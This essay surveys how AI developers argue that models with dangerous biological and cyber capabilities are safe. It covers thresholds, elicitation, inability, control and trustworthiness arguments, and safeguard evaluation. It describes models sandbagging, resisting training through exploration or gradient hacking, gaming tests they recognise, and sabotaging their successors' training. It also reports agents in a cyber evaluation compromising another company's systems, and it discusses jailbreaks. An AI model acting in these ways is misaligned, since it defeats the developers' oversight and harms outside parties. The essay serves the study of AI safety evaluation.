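# Showing that an AI model with dangerous capabilities is safe to use

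## What changes when a model is found to have dangerous capabilities

A dangerous capability is an AI model's ability to contribute to severe harm, on the scale of thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage. The companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, test for such abilities before they release a new model. Until about 2025, the tests mostly indicated that models could not help anyone carry out a serious attack, so developers could release them without proving much about their protections. Developers of the strongest models can no longer rely on such results. They now have to show that a model which could contribute to a catastrophe will not do so in practice.

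The clearest example so far comes from computer security. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that experts used the company's model GPT-6 Astra to attack a browser and an operating system hardened to resist attack. Astra found previously unknown flaws, called zero-days, and turned them into working attacks. In one case, opening a single file in the browser let the attack break out of the browser's protected area and run commands on the computer.

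Dangerous capabilities are harder to judge in biology than in software, where evaluators can run an exploit to see whether it works. Nobody can responsibly carry out the biological equivalent to its end, so the verdict depends on expert opinion about how far partial help would take someone. OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and run code on a user's behalf, in July 2025. The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), the safety report published with it, describes how seven experts in biosafety and biosecurity each spent three to five hours trying it on potentially dangerous tasks. They rated its success at about 7.7 on a scale of 1 to 10. They expected it to help graduate students and researchers with laboratory experience most, perhaps by compressing days of research into minutes. A beginner would still need practical skill, and some of the model's errors could have set back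 even a semi-experienced person by months.

### Tests, thresholds and elicitation

A capability evaluation tests what a model can do when testers elicit its best performance. Testers use proxy tasks because they cannot let the model attack a real power grid. In security, these are often capture-the-flag challenges, in which the model must break into deliberately vulnerable software and retrieve hidden text. In biology, most are questions about laboratory work, and the results can suggest different conclusions. Every model that OpenAI compared, including the much older GPT-4o, beat the average human score of 40% on 350 virology troubleshooting questions, but none reached the median expert score of 42% on open-ended questions about faulty laboratory protocols.

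To turn such results into a decision, a developer needs a capability threshold, which is a level of ability, fixed in advance, at which it says stronger safeguards are required. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, developed the idea in its 2023 *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)*. It proposed that developers state what level of capability their current protections could handle and under what conditions going further would be too dangerous. One of its examples was a model that could guide a would-be terrorist through biological protocols. The developer would have to stop users from getting that help and prevent anyone from stealing the model. If it could not stop users from getting the help, it would have to withhold the model, even from its own staff.

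The thresholds now in use follow this pattern. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) defines one for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, which a model reaches when it can "significantly assist" people with a basic scientific or technical background in obtaining, producing or deploying them. OpenAI's "High" threshold in biology is the ability to meaningfully help a novice create severe biological harm. A model reaches OpenAI's higher "Critical" threshold in cybersecurity if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened critical systems without human intervention, or devise and carry out a novel attack on a hardened target given only a high-level goal.

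No test score translates directly into "significantly" or "meaningfully", so somebody has to decide which score counts as reaching a threshold. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes Google DeepMind's practice of mapping each threshold onto a concrete score.

The score also depends on elicitation, the work of drawing out a model's full ability. A model that refuses every biology question will fail a biology test even if it could have answered correctly. Testers therefore use a version without safeguards that answers every request, which developers call "helpful-only", and give it tools, better prompts, repeated attempts or further training. OpenAI still describes its results as a lower bound, because someone with more time or a better set-up might get more out of the same model. This makes the results hard to use as evidence that a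 model cannot do something.

### The inability argument

Researchers call the old, easy answer an inability argument: the model is safe because it could not do the dangerous thing in any realistic setting, even with no safeguards. The argument has more parts than it seems to. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) describes its standard structure roughly as follows.

1. A red team, meaning people whom the developer engages to play the attacker, works out how users or the model itself could cause the harm if nothing restrained the model.
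2. The team designs proxy tasks that a model would have to pass in order to carry out any of those plans.
3. The model fails the tasks, even after further training aimed at passing them.
4. That training reliably brings out whatever relevant ability the model has.
5. The model will go on failing for as long as it is in use, despite later modifications.
6. The red team is about as good as real attackers at thinking of plans.

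Clymer and colleagues single out the claim about the red team's skill as hard to justify. Outsiders will build software around the model that the red team never thought of, so the developer has to argue that the resulting improvements will be small, or that it can watch for them and reassess.

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) works through this argument for cyberattacks. It starts with the easiest ways a model could add to the danger, such as helping a technically minded non-expert look for flaws in critical infrastructure as well as a cybersecurity apprentice could. A model that can't do this is unlikely to manage anything harder. This approach saves a great deal of testing, but a single success on an easy task breaks the argument. The template has no test for new kinds of attack and relies on monitoring after release to catch them.

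The argument is attractive to developers because, if a model cannot help someone cause serious harm, it hardly matters who uses it, how hard they try to get around its restrictions, or whether someone steals a copy. Once a model passes the threshold, the developer has to consider all three.

In practice, the argument weakens before that point. The UK AI Security Institute's *Safety case template for 'inability' arguments* warns that confidence in it should fall as scores approach a threshold, because it becomes less clear whether the tests capture the ability that matters and whether the threshold is in the right place. The model might also be deliberately doing worse than it can, which is called sandbagging.

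Once a model is found to have dangerous capabilities, its developer can no longer argue that it is unable to cause harm, and has to argue from the safeguards around it or from its conduct. Clymer and colleagues call the first argument "control" (the model cannot cause the harm given the measures around it) and the second "trustworthiness" (it could, but it reliably behaves as intended). For much more powerful systems they add "deference", which relies on the judgment of AI advisers that have earned trust to show that other AI systems are safe. In Transformer's early 2025 article *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break*, Lawrence Chan of METR said the claim becomes that the AI cannot do dangerous things "given we're looking at it super hard".

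Developers still have to make some inability claims after this change, but narrower ones. A developer who relies on control, for example, must show that users and models can't evade the controls. The AI Security Institute adds that an argument based on safeguards against misuse must also show that the system can't intentionally cause the harm by itself. But the methods behind the newer arguments are much less mature. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) point out in *Safety cases for frontier AI* that nobody had yet tested these methods under real conditions, and that developers would come to depend on them just when the stakes were higher.

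### The kinds of safeguard

A safeguard, which many documents call a "mitigation", is any measure that keeps a dangerous capability from causing harm. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests. They also use classifiers, separate programs that check users' messages and the model's replies and block whatever looks dangerous. For ChatGPT agent, OpenAI used a fast classifier to pick out conversations about biology and a slower reasoning model to judge them. Developers also ban accounts, check who their customers are, and restrict the most sensitive functions to people and organisations they have vetted. Removing the capability from the model altogether would be ideal, but Shah and colleagues report that this remains technically elusive and may damage too many beneficial uses. Developers also protect the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because a thief who copies them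 can run the model without the developer's monitoring. Anthropic has begun to restrict how fast data can leave the systems that hold its weights, because such a large file takes time to move and unusual traffic can reveal a theft. Alignment training aims to make the model itself follow its developer's intentions and do only what it has permission to do.

### Two routes to harm

These measures address two different problems. In misuse, a person deliberately uses the model to cause harm. In misalignment, the model knowingly does something harmful that its developer did not intend, and there may be no malicious user anywhere. Shah and colleagues separate the two by asking who the adversary is. (They also describe honest mistakes by AI systems and harms that arise from many actors at once, and set both aside as calling for other remedies.)

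People who want to misuse a model usually need a jailbreak, a way of prompting it that gets past its restrictions. Developers worry most about universal jailbreaks, which work for nearly all harmful requests in a field. Anthropic explains that making a weapon takes a long series of steps and repeated help, so an isolated answer that slips through is of little use to an attacker, while a method that works every time could be very useful.

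Identity checks and account bans do little against a misaligned model, because the customer may be honest. Monitoring still helps, but it has to cover the model's reasoning and actions as well as users' requests. A model's resistance to jailbreaks is very little evidence of what it will do when nobody is attacking it. Outsiders can misuse a model only once they have access to it, but the model itself can act harmfully while its developer is still training or testing it. In 2026, for example, agents running one of OpenAI's cyber evaluations compromised the systems of another company, Hugging Face. OpenAI paused certain training for two weeks to strengthen isolation and monitoring, and its account of Astra treats misuse and unauthorised action by the model as separate pathways that each need safeguards.

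### When the thresholds gave way

In the same early 2025 article, Transformer reported that Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, which develops tests of control measures, predicted that "inability arguments will fail over the next year". By September 2024, an OpenAI model had already scored 75% on a task about correcting errors in laboratory instructions, close to the roughly 79% scored by human experts with internet access. The task came from a set of biology tests published that July. Chan thought the field was "not at all" ready for what would follow.

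In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with tighter security for the weights and new classifiers, which at first targeted only biological weapons. It had judged its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, to be far enough below its weapons threshold to need only basic protections. Opus 4 did clearly better on some of the proxy tasks, and some outside red-teamers said it performed qualitatively differently from any model they had tested. In July, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as "High" in biology. Each recent model had improved only a little on the last, but OpenAI reasoned that earlier ones were already close to the threshold and that enough small improvements would take a model past it. It soon gave the reasoning version of GPT-5 the same classification. In the second International AI Safety Report, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe such decisions as a pattern across several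 companies.

Models took longer to reach OpenAI's "High" threshold in cybersecurity, but then advanced quickly. In July 2025 ChatGPT agent was still below that threshold. Neither it nor the other models tested could complete a break-in to a simulated retailer's network, even with hints. In February 2026 OpenAI released the first model it treated as "High" in cybersecurity. On 1 September, less than fourteen months after the failed break-in, it designated Astra as "Critical", the first of its models to reach that level. Shlegeris's forecast looks about right for biology, if "fail" means that developers stopped being willing to rely on the argument. Nobody had shown that the models of 2025 could actually enable a novice to produce a weapon.

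### Showing danger and failing to rule it out

A developer's announcement may not mean that it has confirmed a dangerous capability. Anthropic wrote that it "could not rule out" the need for stronger protections on Opus 4, and that it was still working out whether the model required them. OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that ChatGPT agent could meaningfully help a novice. An OpenAI staff member quoted by Fortune (2025) could not say for sure that it would, but still thought that releasing it without comprehensive safeguards would have been "deeply irresponsible". With Astra, by contrast, OpenAI had working exploits and concluded that the model met the threshold.

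A developer who cannot rule out a dangerous capability cannot use the inability argument, even if no one has shown that the model has the capability. This is because a safety argument of the kind Buhl and colleagues describe starts from the presumption that a system is unsafe until someone makes a convincing case otherwise. Anthropic's policy similarly requires stronger protections both when a model has reached a capability threshold and when the company has not yet determined that the model is sufficiently far below it. Such uncertain cases may become more common, since Bengio and colleagues find that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, which makes reassuring test results harder to trust.

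Safeguards matter more once a model is known to have a dangerous capability. If a developer merely hasn't ruled the capability out, an attacker who gets past the classifiers may still fail because the model isn't good enough. Anthropic kept open the option of removing the new protections from Opus 4 if later tests ruled out the danger. But an attacker who gets past Astra's safeguards reaches a capability that its developer has already seen work.

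## Why showing safety is harder than finding danger

A few working exploits were enough for OpenAI to conclude that GPT-6 Astra could break into hardened software. No demonstration of that kind could show that Astra's safeguards will hold, because that claim covers every attempt anyone will ever make to get past them, and most of those attempts haven't happened yet.

### One success against many failures

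Computer security had this problem long before AI developers did. Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, explains that if a system counts as secure only when no attack on it will ever succeed, a single break-in shows that it is insecure. A year without a break-in doesn't show that the system is secure, because a successful attack could still come. Herley had used a six-character password at a large online retailer for fifteen years without incident, but that record can't refute the claim that the password is insecure.

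Engineers can make the problem more manageable by choosing a list of goals, such as resistance to certain known attacks, and observing whether the system meets them. But an attacker may use a method that isn't on the list, so a system can meet every goal and still fail. Mathematical proofs of security have a similar limit, since each one starts from assumptions about what attackers can do.

Safety is even harder to show for general-purpose AI models, because people can ask them almost anything in ordinary language. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, concludes that no finite set of tests can give comprehensive assurance about such a system. Its possible inputs and outputs are effectively unlimited, so nobody can say what share of them the tests have covered. Casper, Mindermann and colleagues (2026), in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety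 Research Priorities*, write that tests cannot yet rule out a given harmful capability or behaviour, and that the worst behaviour testers find is usually only a lower bound on the worst the model could do. In one competition they cite, entrants found more than 60,000 exploits against the safeguards of 19 AI systems already in commercial use. Failed attacks are still evidence of safety, and testers can calculate how many are needed to support a claim of a low failure rate, but the calculation assumes that future attackers will resemble the testers.

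In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue that passing a capability test conclusively shows that a model has the capability, but failing is weak evidence that it doesn't, because testers have no principled way to tell whether they have drawn out everything the model can do. On one benchmark, GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of the instances of a common type of memory flaw. After another team built better software around the same model, it exploited 71% of them on the first attempt and all of them when allowed several attempts.

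"The model cannot do it" and "nobody will get past the safeguards" are the same kind of claim, because a single counterexample disproves either. If one is harder to support than the other, the difference must come from how well testers can find a counterexample before anyone else does.

### What testers have that attackers lack

Barnett and Thiergart point out that, to judge the risk of misuse, capability testers only need to get more out of a model than an attacker could, rather than find everything it could ever do. Testers have an advantage because they can use the version without safeguards and train it specifically on dangerous tasks, while outsiders have to use the product as sold. If a team with these advantages still can't get the model to do something dangerous, an outsider will probably fail too.

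Testers lose this advantage if someone steals the weights or the developer publishes them, because attackers can then do the same further training. The advantage may also be too small against a state with large resources and its own specialists. Barnett and Thiergart thought testers could outperform attackers in principle, but that the evaluations of 2024 did not come close to showing that they did.

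A safeguard tester has less to work with, because testing the version without safeguards can't show whether the safeguards hold. The tester has to attack the protected system, much as an outsider would. If the attacks fail, the developer has to treat that as evidence that everyone who tries later will fail too. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* (2025) explains that this requires a test team at least as dangerous as the people the developer worries about. That standard can be reasonable for lone terrorists, since a hundred full-time contractors probably outnumber all those who might try to use a model and are likely to be more skilled. But no developer can hire a team to match the entire machine-learning research community, which will go on publishing new methods after the test is over.

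Redwood Research proposes treating the result as valid for a limited period and repeating the test as methods improve. If the model stays on the developer's own servers, the developer can notice changes and respond. The comparison between the red team and lone attackers also remains valid, because both can read the same new papers. Redwood Research wrote this about drawing out capabilities, and I see no reason it shouldn't also apply to safeguards, with one complication.

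The red team works for a few weeks, but attackers can keep trying for as long as the model is in service. Once one of them finds a method that works, the others can copy it.

### Safety depends on more than the model

Once someone has demonstrated that a model has a capability, nothing that happens later makes the demonstration untrue, even if the capability depends on tools, as GPT-4 Turbo's did. But a claim that a model is safe can become false without any change to the model, for example if a company switches off a monitor or someone publishes a new jailbreak.

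Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, go further and argue that questions about safety mostly make no sense until someone specifies where and how people will use the model. Their best example is phishing, in which a criminal sends an email that lures the reader to a malicious page. The email may be an ordinary deadline reminder with a link. The harmful part is on the linked page, which the model isn't shown, so the model could avoid writing phishing emails only by refusing to write emails at all. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want most defences against misuse to sit outside the model, in places such as email scanners. They allow a few exceptions where the content is harmful however it is used, such as child sexual abuse material.

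In his reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property* (2024), Cullen O'Keefe objects to the blanket claim that safety is not a model property. He argues that some protections belong in the model and others in the system around it, and that choosing between them takes skill. He is right about where to put protections, but a developer who trains a model to refuse still has to look outside the model to find out whether the refusals are enough. Training that deters a customer on a company's website does little once the weights are public because, as Casper and colleagues note, people can fairly easily remove such safeguards from a model they have downloaded.

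Older branches of engineering assume that a system's safety depends on its setting. In *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025) write that safety engineers assess a self-driving car for particular roads, speed limits and weather, whereas work on the most capable AI models typically considers dangers without reference to a specific use. The setting also includes the developer's own organisation. Casper and colleagues write that when a company discovers worrying behaviour in a model, much of the resulting risk depends on whether its staff escalate the problem or play it down. They add that audits of how AI companies handle such problems are uncommon.

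A safeguard also has to allow legitimate use. People testing for a dangerous capability can ignore this requirement because they are trying to make the model as helpful as possible to an attacker. A developer could make almost any model safe by having it refuse every request, so a test of safeguards should check both that they stop dangerous uses and that they leave the rest of the product usable.

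### The cost of being wrong

A developer that overrates a model's capabilities takes unnecessary precautions, but one that overrates a safeguard may get other people killed. A developer that is unsure about capabilities can therefore assume that the model is dangerous, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) recommends that decision-makers take the milder step of treating capability results as lower bounds and keeping a conservative margin above them. Doubt about safeguards can't be handled the same way, because a developer that assumes a dangerous model's safeguards will fail has no good reason to release the model.

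Unnecessary precautions are a burden too, and Herley shows why they tend to accumulate. A successful attack eventually corrects people who trust a safeguard that doesn't work, but nothing corrects people who insist on one they don't need, because the absence of attacks looks the same whether the safeguard was essential or useless. New information can therefore justify adding a precaution but never removing one. Even to use its option of removing Opus 4's new protections, Anthropic would have to prove another negative.

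A successful attack can reveal that trust in a model was mistaken, but when the risk is catastrophic, that attack may itself be the catastrophe. Navaie therefore asks for stronger evidence as the possible harm becomes more severe and harder to reverse. Aviation regulators, for example, aim for less than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. Navaie offers this figure only as an analogy, because AI developers have neither the accident records nor the stable conditions that would make such a number meaningful.

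### Could it, and would it?

Besides addressing misuse, a developer must show that the model won't cause harm of its own accord, and here the gap between finding a capability and showing safety is wider. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, explains why in *When can we trust model evaluations?* (2023). He distinguishes capability evaluations, which test whether a model could do something if it tried, from alignment evaluations (he later called them "safety evaluations"), which test when it would try. He then sorts evaluations by method and asks what an evaluator must assume to trust each one.

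| Method | What the evaluator does | What the evaluator must assume | What it can measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour without further training | Sets the model tasks and scores the results | The model is not gaming the evaluation | Capability or alignment |
| Reinforcement learning on the task | Rewards the model for succeeding, then tests it | No "exploration hacking": the model does not avoid the actions that training would reward | Mainly capability |
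| Training on worked examples | Trains the model on a random part of a set of examples, then tests it on the rest | No "gradient hacking": the model does not manipulate how training changes it | Essentially only capability |
| Understanding | Assesses how well people understand the model's internal workings | Hubinger wrote only "???" | Alignment, if anyone can make it work |

Training helps because if a model deliberately gives wrong answers to questions it could get right, training it on the right answers should remove the habit. Reinforcement learning is less dependable because it can only reward what the model tries, and the model may never attempt the dangerous task. Training on worked examples avoids this problem, but someone has to be able to write them. To defeat training on examples, a model would have to predict how changes to its own workings would affect it and use this to its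 advantage. Hubinger thought this so difficult that evaluators could probably trust training on examples until models were well beyond human ability.

None of this helps much with alignment. Training a model to do something harmful can show whether it is able to, but not whether it would have done so without the training. Training it to behave well doesn't show whether it is aligned either, because a deceptive model could easily learn to look well behaved. That leaves tests of ordinary behaviour, which a model can game if it recognises them as tests. Hubinger proposed studying what happens inside the model instead, for example by examining its mechanisms throughout training to make sure it never becomes deceptive. He acknowledged that nobody knew how to reliably measure whether people understood a model well enough.

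In 2023 he thought closing this gap could wait, because most models could not cause a catastrophe even if they tried. In July 2026, Casper and colleagues still judged that AI systems lacked the abilities needed to escape human control, but they also said evidence of those abilities was growing.

Later experiments broadly support his ranking of the methods. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), one team trained five models, some of which hid their ability under certain conditions, and a second team tried to work out which ones. The second team could not do so reliably, but training on a single correct demonstration of the task consistently brought out the hidden ability. In *Exploration Hacking* (2026), Jang, Falck and colleagues found that models could be specially trained to resist reinforcement learning, and that training on examples quickly restored the suppressed ability. In both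 studies, the researchers had to create the underperforming models themselves, so a model that learned to hide its abilities on its own might respond differently.

### Capability tests are less reliable than they look

In October 2023 Hubinger claimed that further training and careful engineering could make capability evaluations reliable and robust. A commenter strongly disagreed, arguing that new ways of drawing out a model's abilities appear often and without warning, and that a model combined with tools may be able to do far more than the model alone. Hubinger conceded that his statement had probably been too strong, but still thought the problem was "not that bad". He argued that better software around a model had usually brought small gains compared with building a bigger model, and that developers could test the model directly for skills, such as correcting its own mistakes, that would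 make such software more effective. He added that developers could limit a powerful model to their own staff and a few partners whose set-ups they could check.

The point about small gains has become less convincing. GPT-4 Turbo's rise from 5% to 71% came from better software alone. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report AI capabilities, also cites work by METR in which the elicitation method mattered much more on certain tasks than the model version. Limiting access is a better answer, but a developer who needs it to keep a model safe is already depending on a safeguard, and can no longer claim that capability tests are reliable on their own.

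Redwood Research worries more about what it calls "more boring failures" than about models scheming against their training. Worked examples are expensive, so a developer may not have enough of them. Human examples may also teach a model the wrong approach. On one set of AI research tasks, AI agents checked their score about eight times as often as the human participants did, so a model trained to copy people might do worse than one left to work in its own way. Training on a small number of tasks can also miss a problem. Suppose a developer has ten dangerous tasks, trains the model on five and tests it on the other five. If the model holds back only on secret cooperation with other AI systems, and that task falls in the test half, the training won't include the only task where the model holds back. Redwood Research concludes that how well elicitation works is "a messy empirical question".

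These objections reduce the advantage of capability testing but don't remove it. Evaluators can hide an ability in a model and see whether their methods recover it, which gives them some idea of how often those methods fail. But researchers have not yet agreed on what would count as success for Hubinger's understanding-based tests.

### Passing a test does not prove danger

One can also argue that danger is harder to show than safety. Planned Obsolescence's *Dangerous capability tests should be harder* (2024) describes a repeated pattern in biology. A model does well on a test of knowledge, and critics reply that knowing facts is different from working in a laboratory. Experts then write a harder test about fixing faulty laboratory procedures. If a model passes that, critics can point out that a beginner wouldn't know what to ask or how to handle the equipment. A model that fails such a test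 is probably safe, but passing doesn't prove that a model is dangerous.

The blog's proposed solution is a much more demanding trial, in which non-experts would have three months, $50,000 and a secure laboratory to complete a relatively harmless biological project from start to finish. Half would have an AI mentor and half would have only the internet. Even then, people would disagree about whether a success rate of 5% would justify drastic action or whether it would take 50%. Bengio and colleagues also report that it is unclear whether current biological and chemical evaluations underestimate or overestimate the risk, partly because most of them test one AI tool at a time, whereas a real project might use several.

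Both asymmetries can hold because they concern different claims. A success proves that the model can do the task in the test, but how much that matters outside the test depends on how closely the task resembles the harm. The two can be very close in cybersecurity, as with Astra's working exploits, but they are far apart in biology. Tests of safeguards have the same gap, since a successful jailbreak proves that someone got past the safeguards, not that anyone could have used the answer to hurt people. The claim that a model is probably safe if it fails a biology test is also weaker than it sounds because, as the post itself notes, the human experts could use tools in the test of laboratory procedures and the models could not.

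A gap in the tests is not evidence of danger either. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that leaving tools, users or permissions found in real use out of an evaluation creates uncertainty, but does not prove that the model has a hidden dangerous capability.

### How much of the asymmetry survives

The purely logical part still holds, but it separates positive findings from negative ones, and developers need negative findings in both kinds of test. When models were weak, developers needed to show that a model failed at dangerous tasks. They could test this using privileged access and further training, and the model often failed by a wide margin. Clymer and colleagues hold that an argument based on such failures needs a wide margin, because it is difficult to rule out that later modifications will make a model dangerous. Now developers need to show that attackers fail against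 the safeguards and that the model does not choose to do harm. They have weaker tools for testing the first claim and, according to Hubinger, no dependable test of the second.

Safety is hardest to show when the claim is that no attack will ever succeed, but developers can make a narrower claim. They can specify which attackers they have in mind, what harm they mean to prevent and how long they expect the safeguards to hold. Herley's argument depends on the claim having no time limit. If a developer claims that nobody will extract a certain kind of help before the next review, events can eventually show whether the claim was right, provided that the developer would notice a failure.

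## Stating the claim and measuring the model without its safeguards

A claim limited to certain attackers, harms and dates still has to specify which version of the model it covers, in what setting, and how much risk the developer will accept. Without these details, nobody can tell which test results would count against the claim.

### What the claim has to specify

A claim can also be ambiguous about how much harm it covers. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on the most dangerous capabilities, defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet Californian and European law, includes risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. A cyberattack that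 caused $5 billion in damage and killed nobody would fall below the first threshold and well above the second.

The claim must also specify which people it covers, since a safeguard that stops a biology student may not stop a government laboratory. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets its threshold for known chemical and biological weapons around people with a basic technical background, meaning something like an undergraduate science degree. For new weapons that could do as much damage as COVID-19 or more, it describes a team with millions of dollars and support from recent PhD graduates of leading programmes. Anthropic recommends that, once AI can automate the work of top research teams, developers also guard against teams backed by the strongest states and against their own staff, including the chief executive.

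People can attack computers and read about biology without AI, so developers usually ask how much a model adds. The same model appears to add less when they compare it with a later baseline. For its "High" threshold in biology, OpenAI compares the model with the tools available in 2021. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) uses a world without generative AI. For new weapons, Anthropic suggests comparing the model with a world that has only the best models of 2023.

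A model's name doesn't identify the version or the setting in which it is used. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, a position paper from the research organisation FAR.AI, notes that Google once let customers train Gemini 1.5 further on any data they liked, which made it trivial to remove the safeguards. Evidence about the ordinary chat product would have been little help in judging the safety of that service. Google DeepMind now assesses a new model's dangerous capabilities before its first external release, then decides whether later versions have changed enough to need another assessment.

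The claim also needs an end date, or at least a list of events that would end it. Anthropic publishes a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. OpenAI records the foreseeable conditions under which its reasons for accepting a risk may no longer hold.

When the concern is misalignment, the claim treats the model itself as the attacker. Anthropic recommends that developers argue their AI systems will not carry out sabotage that irreversibly and substantially raises the odds of a later global catastrophe. It expects such sabotage to matter first inside AI companies, where a model that staff rely on heavily could interfere with the training of its successors or with the evidence about its own safety. The setting described in the claim therefore includes what the model can access on the company's own systems.

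### From a usage rule to a requirement

The AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* shows how to turn a rule for users into a requirement for safeguards. A company's rules may forbid users from using the model to perform malicious cyberattacks. That rule applies only to users, so the company would not have broken it even if every user did. The Institute rewrites it as a requirement that safeguards prevent users from being able to use the model for such attacks, which the company can fail to meet. The Institute adds that the requirement should preferably name the attackers it covers and the assumptions behind it.

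With those details filled in, the requirement might read as follows:

> For six months after release, the safeguards on the hosted model will stop any person or small group with ordinary technical training and less than $100,000 from using it to carry out a cyberattack that causes more than $1 billion in damage. This claim covers only attacks that they could not have carried out without the model. It assumes that nobody steals the weights and that vetted customers do not share their access.

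These figures are invented, apart from the $1 billion, but each is specific enough for a critic to dispute. A critic might point out, for example, that criminal groups have far more than $100,000. If a thief copied the weights, the claim would no longer apply, and the developer could not keep citing it.

As in capability tests, the developer needs a proxy claim that testers can check. One example is that a red team with the same training and budget cannot get the protected model to produce a working attack on a certain kind of hardened system. The developer then needs a reason to think that people who fail at this task would also fail to cause the larger harm.

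The example is still flawed because it requires the safeguards to stop every such attacker. A more honest requirement would state what chance of failure the developer accepts.

### The Institute's five steps

Stating the requirements is the first of five steps that the AI Security Institute recommends for evaluating safeguards against misuse. In the second, the developer describes the safeguards it plans to use. The Institute sorts them by what they do:

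- System safeguards stop people who already have access from getting harmful behaviour out of the system. Refusal training and classifiers fit here.
- Access safeguards keep dangerous people from reaching the system at all, as identity checks and account bans do.
- Maintenance safeguards keep the others effective over time. A programme for finding and fixing new jailbreaks would be one.

Each kind of safeguard needs its own test. If a developer gives its red team ready-made accounts, the team can learn a lot about the classifiers but nothing about whether a criminal could have opened an account. A maintenance safeguard has to be tested over weeks or months, for instance by measuring how long the developer takes to fix a jailbreak after someone reports it. The scheme doesn't include protection against model theft, so the example's assumption about stolen weights would need separate evidence.

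The third step is to gather and document evidence. The Institute lists red-team exercises against all the safeguards together or individual ones, tests on existing collections of requests, and automated attacks that use AI. It wants outsiders either to produce some of this evidence or to assess what the developer has produced. Results for one safeguard can reveal weaknesses, but the requirement concerns the whole system. A classifier that misses many attacks may matter little if another safeguard catches them.

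Fourth, the developer plans regular reassessments. Finally, it decides whether the evidence and the plan together justify believing that the safeguards meet the requirements and will continue to. The Institute also sees value in having outsiders critique this justification and in publishing a version without the sensitive details.

Because the developer sets the requirements first, outsiders who have seen them can tell if it later lowers them to fit disappointing results. But the process doesn't specify how much evidence is enough. Two companies could follow it and produce identical red-team reports, and one might release its model while the other withheld its own.

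### Why one measurement is not enough

When a model with safeguards gives a tester no useful help, it may have refused, or it may lack the capability to help. An attacker would gain much from getting past the safeguards only if the model had refused.

FAR.AI's position paper therefore recommends that companies test every leading model both without its safeguards and with them. The first test estimates what an attacker could gain if all the safeguards failed or if someone stole the weights. The second shows whether the safeguards work. The table lists the paper's recommendation for each combination of results.

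| | Protected model refuses dangerous requests | Protected model often complies |
|---|---|---|
| **Low dangerous capability** | Probably safe to offer online, and even to publish the weights | May still be safe to release, but the developer needs better safeguards before its next, more capable model |
| **High dangerous capability** | May be safe to offer online with restrictions. The developer must protect the weights, and must have highly reliable safeguards before it lets customers train the model further | Needs stronger safeguards before any release |

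One objection to running both tests is that a developer only needs to show either that the model can't cause the harm or that it reliably refuses to. The FAR.AI researchers reply that the second test helps a company plan, by showing whether its safeguards are ready for a stronger model. That is a reasonable answer for weak models, but the case for both tests is stronger when a model has dangerous capabilities, because no safeguard is perfectly reliable and the developer needs to know how much damage a failure could do.

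Companies often train a model to be helpful and to refuse harmful requests at the same time, so there may be no earlier version without safeguards. They then have to build one for testing, which gives them another dangerous model to guard. If that version keeps some safeguards, the test results can be misleading. Meta described some of its cybersecurity tests as running "without guardrails", but the models still refused some requests, so the scores may have understated what they could do.

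### The FAR.AI demonstration

To show how the two measurements work together, the FAR.AI researchers tested four older models: OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. They had no access to versions without safeguards, so they used about 400 multiple-choice questions from WMDP-Chem, a test of chemistry knowledge that could contribute to dangerous work. The questions are harmless enough that the models almost never refused to answer them, even with safeguards on, so the scores gave a lower bound on each model's chemistry knowledge.

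For the second measurement, they had GPT-4o rewrite the questions as open-ended requests, closer to what someone trying to make a chemical weapon might ask. They kept only the 39 that Llama Guard, a separate safety classifier, labelled unsafe. They then used StrongREJECT, another automated tool, to assess whether the models had complied.

| Model | Correct answers on the chemistry test | Compliance with dangerous requests |
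|---|---|---|
| o1 | 70–75% | 10–15% |
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | 10–15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | 10–15% |

OpenAI's o1 was similar to GPT-4o in knowledge but closer to the two less knowledgeable models in refusals, so both tests were needed to distinguish it from all three.

*Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025), a summary of the same work, sorts the models into the four categories using cut-offs of 60% for knowledge and 20% for compliance. GPT-4o falls into the worst category and o1 into the one where protecting the weights matters most. The other two models count as low in both capability and compliance. Bowen and colleagues call the cut-offs arbitrary, and different ones could change the results considerably. If a score of 80% on the chemistry test were still acceptable, all four models would count as low in capability, and GPT-4o's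 readiness to comply would be a warning about future models rather than a reason to withhold GPT-4o.

The study demonstrates the method, and its researchers claim no more than that. With 39 requests, the gap between 15% compliance and the 20% cut-off is about two requests. Answering multiple-choice chemistry questions is also very different from making a weapon. The study included no jailbreaking, so a low compliance rate showed only how a model responded to plain requests. The position paper treats resistance to deliberate attacks as a further test that companies should report, and as essential for any model with dangerous capabilities.

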